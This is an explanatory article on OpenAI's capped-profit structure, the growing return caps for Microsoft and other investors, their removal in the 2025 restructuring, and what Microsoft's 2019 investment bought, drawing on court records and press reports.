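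The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Alex Irpan described both sides of the debate in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He wrote that critics felt betrayed and asked what would stop OpenAI from later raising the 100x cap to 1,000x, and whether directors with stakes might come to dominate the board. The defenders he described mostly thought AGI could arrive fairly soon and that only a well-funded lab would have any influence over it. Irpan cautiously took OpenAI's side, although he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10%. He thought the critics understood OpenAI's argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it.

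Some people close to OpenAI had similar doubts about the cap. In July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that it was larger than 90% of public companies and therefore neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk told the jury in 2026 that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point", Fortune reported.

OpenAI became valuable enough within seven years for the 100x cap to matter, though the critics were right that it would not affect an ordinary success. By October 2025, the company was worth about $500 billion, and Khosla's maximum return of $5 billion was 1% of that. Khosla had originally bought 5%. Later investors reduced that share, but if it was still above 1%, the cap would have cost Khosla money once OpenAI paid out profits on that scale.

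### How the later caps grew

OpenAI kept its promise to offer lower multiples in later rounds. These are the caps for the investments whose terms are known:

| Investment | Amount | Cap | Most the investor could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures, first round | $50 million | 100x | $5 billion |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion |
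| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | 6x at first | $60 billion at first |

Microsoft's three caps add up to $92 billion, exactly the figure in the leaked documents.

The 2023 cap was different because it grew. Under the agreement, the $60 billion limit would rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the first increase took effect that month, the limit would have developed as follows:

| January | Microsoft's cap on the 2023 investment | Multiple of the $10 billion |
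|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $72 billion | 7.2x |
| 2027 | $104 billion | 10.4x |
| 2030 | $179 billion | 17.9x |
| 2035 | $446 billion | 44.6x |
| 2040 | $1.1 trillion | 111x |

The limit would have doubled about every four years and passed the original 100x in 2040, so the longer OpenAI took to become very profitable, the less the cap would have restricted Microsoft's returns. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, described the 20% increases as applying to investors in general, but the ruling confirms them only for Microsoft's 2023 investment. Irpan's critics had worried that OpenAI would raise the cap later. OpenAI did not raise the multiple offered to new investors, but a cap that grows every year has much the same effect if investors wait long enough.

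The 2023 agreement also settled how to divide profits before investors reached their caps. According to Fortune (2023), which cited the news site Semafor, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would get 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%. Musk's lawyers said the nonprofit would remain at 2% until outside investors had received their $261 billion. At that rate, the nonprofit would have collected about $5 billion by then.

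### The end of the cap

OpenAI removed the caps on October 28, 2025, when it converted the for-profit into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. It said it needed to attract capital, the same reason it had given for adopting the capped-profit structure in 2019. In May 2025, it had told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer traditional, easily understood equity. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure.

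Every shareholder now owns ordinary stock with no limit on returns, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake Taylor valued at about $130 billion (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025), and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, the Foundation kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

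Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps totaled about $272 billion. If that total had stayed fixed, the nonprofit would have received everything above it. It now owns 26% of everything, including the profits that would once have gone almost entirely to investors. It does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI's lifetime payouts are below about $368 billion, and worse if they are higher, ignoring the extra shares, the old 2% and any dilution by new investors. The annual increases in the caps would have raised that threshold over time.

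If OpenAI builds AGI, the nonprofit would get far less from a 26% stake than it would have under a fixed cap on investors' returns. Zvi quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth, that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under a fixed $272 billion cap, more than 99% of that would have gone to the nonprofit, whereas a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion.

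## What Microsoft's $1 billion bought

Microsoft invested more in OpenAI LP than all the other investors combined, less than two years after turning OpenAI away. Internal emails and memos from *Musk v. Altman* show much of its reasoning. Musk's lawyers picked many of them, and GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, called them a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The emails are good evidence of what Microsoft's executives thought at the time, because they were writing frankly to colleagues, but messages that would have helped Microsoft may be missing.

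### The discount of 2016

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella learned of OpenAI when it launched publicly in December 2015, and asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" The announced backers included Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that Microsoft's Azure was trying to catch. By August 2016, AWS was providing OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for the same price if OpenAI would promote Azure. Musk wrote that this condition made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped it, according to emails reported by GeekWire.

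GeekWire's report on those emails says OpenAI agreed to a final price of $50 million, whereas Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) puts it at $10 million. The lower figure is almost certainly right. OpenAI received only $47 million in donations in 2016 and 2017 combined. Altman also described the deal to Musk as a "$50 million compute donation" over three years, which is the difference between $60 million and $10 million.

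At list prices, that discount was worth more than the $38 million Musk gave OpenAI in total. It cost Microsoft less than its list-price value, because list prices include profit. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Nadella testified that the early arrangement was a loss leader meant to bring Microsoft a marketing benefit.

### The $300 million request

In June 2017, Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers for OpenAI to train its Dota 2 program. Altman followed up in August with a request for computing worth "probably something like $300MM at Azure list prices", and said OpenAI could pay for some of it "but not that much". The request was five times the size of the 2016 package and more than ten times OpenAI's total spending in 2017. Altman made it a month before Musk suspended his quarterly gifts, so OpenAI was already looking for a much larger backer while Musk was still donating.

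Jason Zander, one of Microsoft's cloud executives, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Zander thought Altman's and Musk's fame would help Azure, but he was unwilling to "take a complete bath" for that benefit. Musk's reputation may have attracted other backers, but it did not persuade Microsoft, which refused OpenAI while he was its co-chair and invested $1 billion after he left.

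As the discussion continued until January 2018, Microsoft's executives grew less enthusiastic. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Nadella recognized that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than Microsoft's own teams or other customers, but could not tell how the research would help Microsoft. Under the proposed terms, Microsoft would have supplied chips at a loss without gaining access to the technology OpenAI built with them.

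The main argument for saying yes was the risk of losing OpenAI to Amazon. A colleague reported that OpenAI's people had been seen "across the lake", meaning near Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for AWS, criticize Azure and then share "some big new innovation" with Microsoft's competitors. Scott also worried about bad publicity but doubted that OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

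### Scott's question about the donors

In March 2018, about two weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about another plan, a commercial venture to sell AI training hardware and related services. Scott replied on March 7, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The January 2026 ruling, available on FindLaw, treats this email as evidence that Microsoft may have known OpenAI was wronging its donors.

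Scott gave the jury a narrower explanation. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the venture, and that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, a friend on Microsoft's board. GeekWire reported that Scott learned later that year, at the dinner where Altman described the capped-profit company, that Hoffman was investing in it and joining the nonprofit's board. That would have answered Scott's question about Hoffman.

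It makes sense that Scott thought of Hoffman, who had paid OpenAI's bills when Musk would not. But Scott had written about "donors" in the plural and called his objection ideological, which sounds like a concern about OpenAI's purpose. He also testified that he had not known at the time whether OpenAI released its technology openly. Musk's lawyer then produced an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told Scott that OpenAI had been "sharing their work openly".

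None of this shows that Scott knew of a promise to Musk. In the 2019 contracts, OpenAI assured Microsoft that the deal would not break an obligation to anyone else. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that the company's checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Scott did not know whether anyone had checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law. The jury did not have to decide what Microsoft knew, because the claim against Microsoft failed along with Musk's other claims.

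### Why Microsoft changed its mind

By mid-2019, Microsoft's executives were worried about Google. That June, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, sent Satya Nadella and Bill Gates an email headed "thoughts on OpenAI". *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes the message, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had been mistaken to be "highly dismissive" of rival labs' work on games. Google had since used the computing systems behind that work to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its own models because its equipment "wasn't up to the task", and Scott thought the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

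Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this". The email came out through a different case, so Musk's lawyers did not choose it to make Microsoft look bad. But the public copy is heavily redacted, so Scott may have had other reasons.

That same month, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. They argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build. Google already had such a customer in its own AI researchers. OpenAI's need for huge numbers of chips had put Microsoft off in January 2018, but it was now part of OpenAI's appeal. This time Microsoft would also receive a financial stake and rights to some of the technology.

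In February 2019, OpenAI unveiled a program that could continue a short sample of text with coherent sentences. Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text, more promising than the alternatives. Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella, was clear about "wanting us to just do our own".

Hoffman helped bring the two sides together. In the private exchange of October 2022, reported by Heath, Altman called him "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done". Altman didn't say what Hoffman had done, but Hoffman was unusually well placed to help because he sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and his foundation had a stake in OpenAI LP. Musk later challenged the overlap between the boards under antitrust law. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim because Hoffman had left OpenAI's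 board by the time Musk sued, according to Fortune (2025). Her decision did not settle whether Hoffman could represent both companies fairly in 2019.

Altman spent 30 days negotiating the investment contract and signed it in early July, according to *With $1 billion from Microsoft, an AI lab wants to mimic*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Sunday Guardian.

### What the companies announced and what they signed

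OpenAI (2019) and Microsoft (2019) announced the deal on July 22, 2019. Their announcements left out most of the terms that gave Microsoft money or power. The private terms below come from the court ruling and from GeekWire's account of the exhibits:

| | Announced | Agreed privately |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return | Not disclosed | Up to $20 billion |
| Further investment | Not mentioned | An option on a second $1 billion |
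| Computing | Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, with joint work on supercomputers | Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider to both the nonprofit and OpenAI LP, and builder of a supercomputer for them |
| Technology | Microsoft as "preferred partner" for selling some pre-AGI technology | An exclusive one-year license to sell one model, which OpenAI could not make open source during that year |
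| Approval rights | Not mentioned | Approval of major decisions about OpenAI LP |

The announcements were accurate about computing but vague about technology. "Preferred partner" suggests a company that gets the first offer, not an exclusive licensee that can keep everyone else out. Two days after the announcement, Brockman said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). OpenAI had already agreed to license one model, but Brockman's statement could still be true if OpenAI was free to choose which one.

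The model was probably GPT-3, which Microsoft licensed exclusively in September 2020. The license was narrow, but it conflicted with OpenAI's founding aim to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". For a year, OpenAI could not publish the model even if the nonprofit's board thought doing so would serve the public.

OpenAI's announcement said that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean "changing our focus", and presented licensing as a way to avoid that. Microsoft seems to have wanted more than licensing. Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, then held the investment to $1 billion, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Scott and Hood's memo asked for only $1 billion, so the larger figure may include the option. The quoted phrase is short and comes from an opponent's filing, but holding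 back the second billion would have given OpenAI a reason to please Microsoft.

According to the same filing, Microsoft asked OpenAI to keep the 20x return out of the announcement, and OpenAI agreed. When Kahn asked about the cap that week, OpenAI declined to disclose it.

### Hood's view of the cap

In an email of July 14, 2019, Hood dismissively described the cap as larger than 90% of public companies. If Altman signed in early July, she was describing a finished deal rather than arguing for or against one. Her comparison fits Microsoft's own limit of $20 billion much better than a limit on all investors' returns, such as the $500 billion Altman had mentioned to Scott. Only a handful of companies were worth $500 billion in 2019, so "90%" would have been a strange understatement. However, she also called it "Sam's call on his cap", which could refer to a limit on all investors' returns.

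Hood also pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's revenue from selling it computing would far exceed the capped return on its investment. The cap did not limit that revenue, and the contract made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud computing supplier.

### Cash or credits

A Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget at the time that none of the $1 billion investment would be in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (*Microsoft and OpenAI deal fuels AI products, services on Azure*). Kahn also described it as a cash investment. Credits would have cost Microsoft much less than $1 billion, and OpenAI could not have used them to pay salaries.

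Some accounts make the investment sound more like a loan of computers. *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, a short news item, reports that Nadella told the New York Times much of the money would ultimately return to Microsoft. That is compatible with a cash investment, since OpenAI could receive cash and then spend it on Azure. In 2018, cloud computing made up about 59% of OpenAI's spending. At that rate, roughly $590 million of the billion would have gone back to Microsoft, and the share would have been higher if computing costs kept growing faster than pay.

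The remaining $410 million would still have been more than ten times everything Musk gave. The rest of Microsoft's $1 billion bought computing that OpenAI badly wanted. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### How the veto worked

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists the "Major Decisions" that needed the limited partners' approval. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, with votes weighted by how much each had contributed.

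With 85% of the contributions, Microsoft could block a major decision by itself. The other limited partners would have needed to increase their combined $176 million nearly sixfold to outvote it. But Microsoft could not force a decision, because OpenAI Nonprofit still ran the partnership.

Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake. This was probably true, since employees and the nonprofit also held interests in the company. But contributions, not ownership, decided these votes, and Microsoft had made a large majority of the contributions. A reader in 2019 could not have told from Brockman's answer that Microsoft had a veto.

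Microsoft's veto also weakened OpenAI's offer to merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a dangerous race. Unless the contracts made an exception, such a merger would have needed the consent of Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose.

Microsoft apparently never used the veto. Wetter testified that the company had not rejected any request for approval. This is limited reassurance, because OpenAI had little reason to propose anything it expected Microsoft to refuse.

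### From one donor to one company

OpenAI defended the deal by saying that the nonprofit stayed in control and that the license excluded AGI. The 2019 contracts support both points. Nadella testified that the first agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology once it reached AGI, Piedmont Exedra reported. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI would refuse to license technology if doing so went against its mission. The AGI exclusion lasted until the 2025 restructuring, when Microsoft gained rights to that technology as well.

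Critics thought a lab founded to keep AI out of corporate hands was becoming dependent on a corporation. *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) called the deal a quick solution to OpenAI's funding needs but "an about-face of sorts". In September 2020, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Some people at Microsoft shared the concern, and notes from an executives' meeting that October include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI.

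After its 2019 investment, Microsoft had a license to one model, but no seat on the nonprofit's board (although Brockman said it was entitled to one) and no power to choose OpenAI's research, so "captured" overstates what it bought. It obtained broader rights to the technology only with its later investments. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and was "taking a massive dependency" on the smaller company.

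The critics were right that OpenAI had given Microsoft a stronger hold over it than Musk had. Musk could stop donating whenever he liked, and he did, but he had no contractual veto over OpenAI's structure and did not supply its computers. Microsoft's contract made its money more dependable than Musk's, but it also gave Microsoft that veto and made it OpenAI's cloud supplier. OpenAI had gone to Google when Microsoft refused to provide cheap computing for the Dota project, but after July 2019 it was committed to buying cloud computing only from Microsoft.
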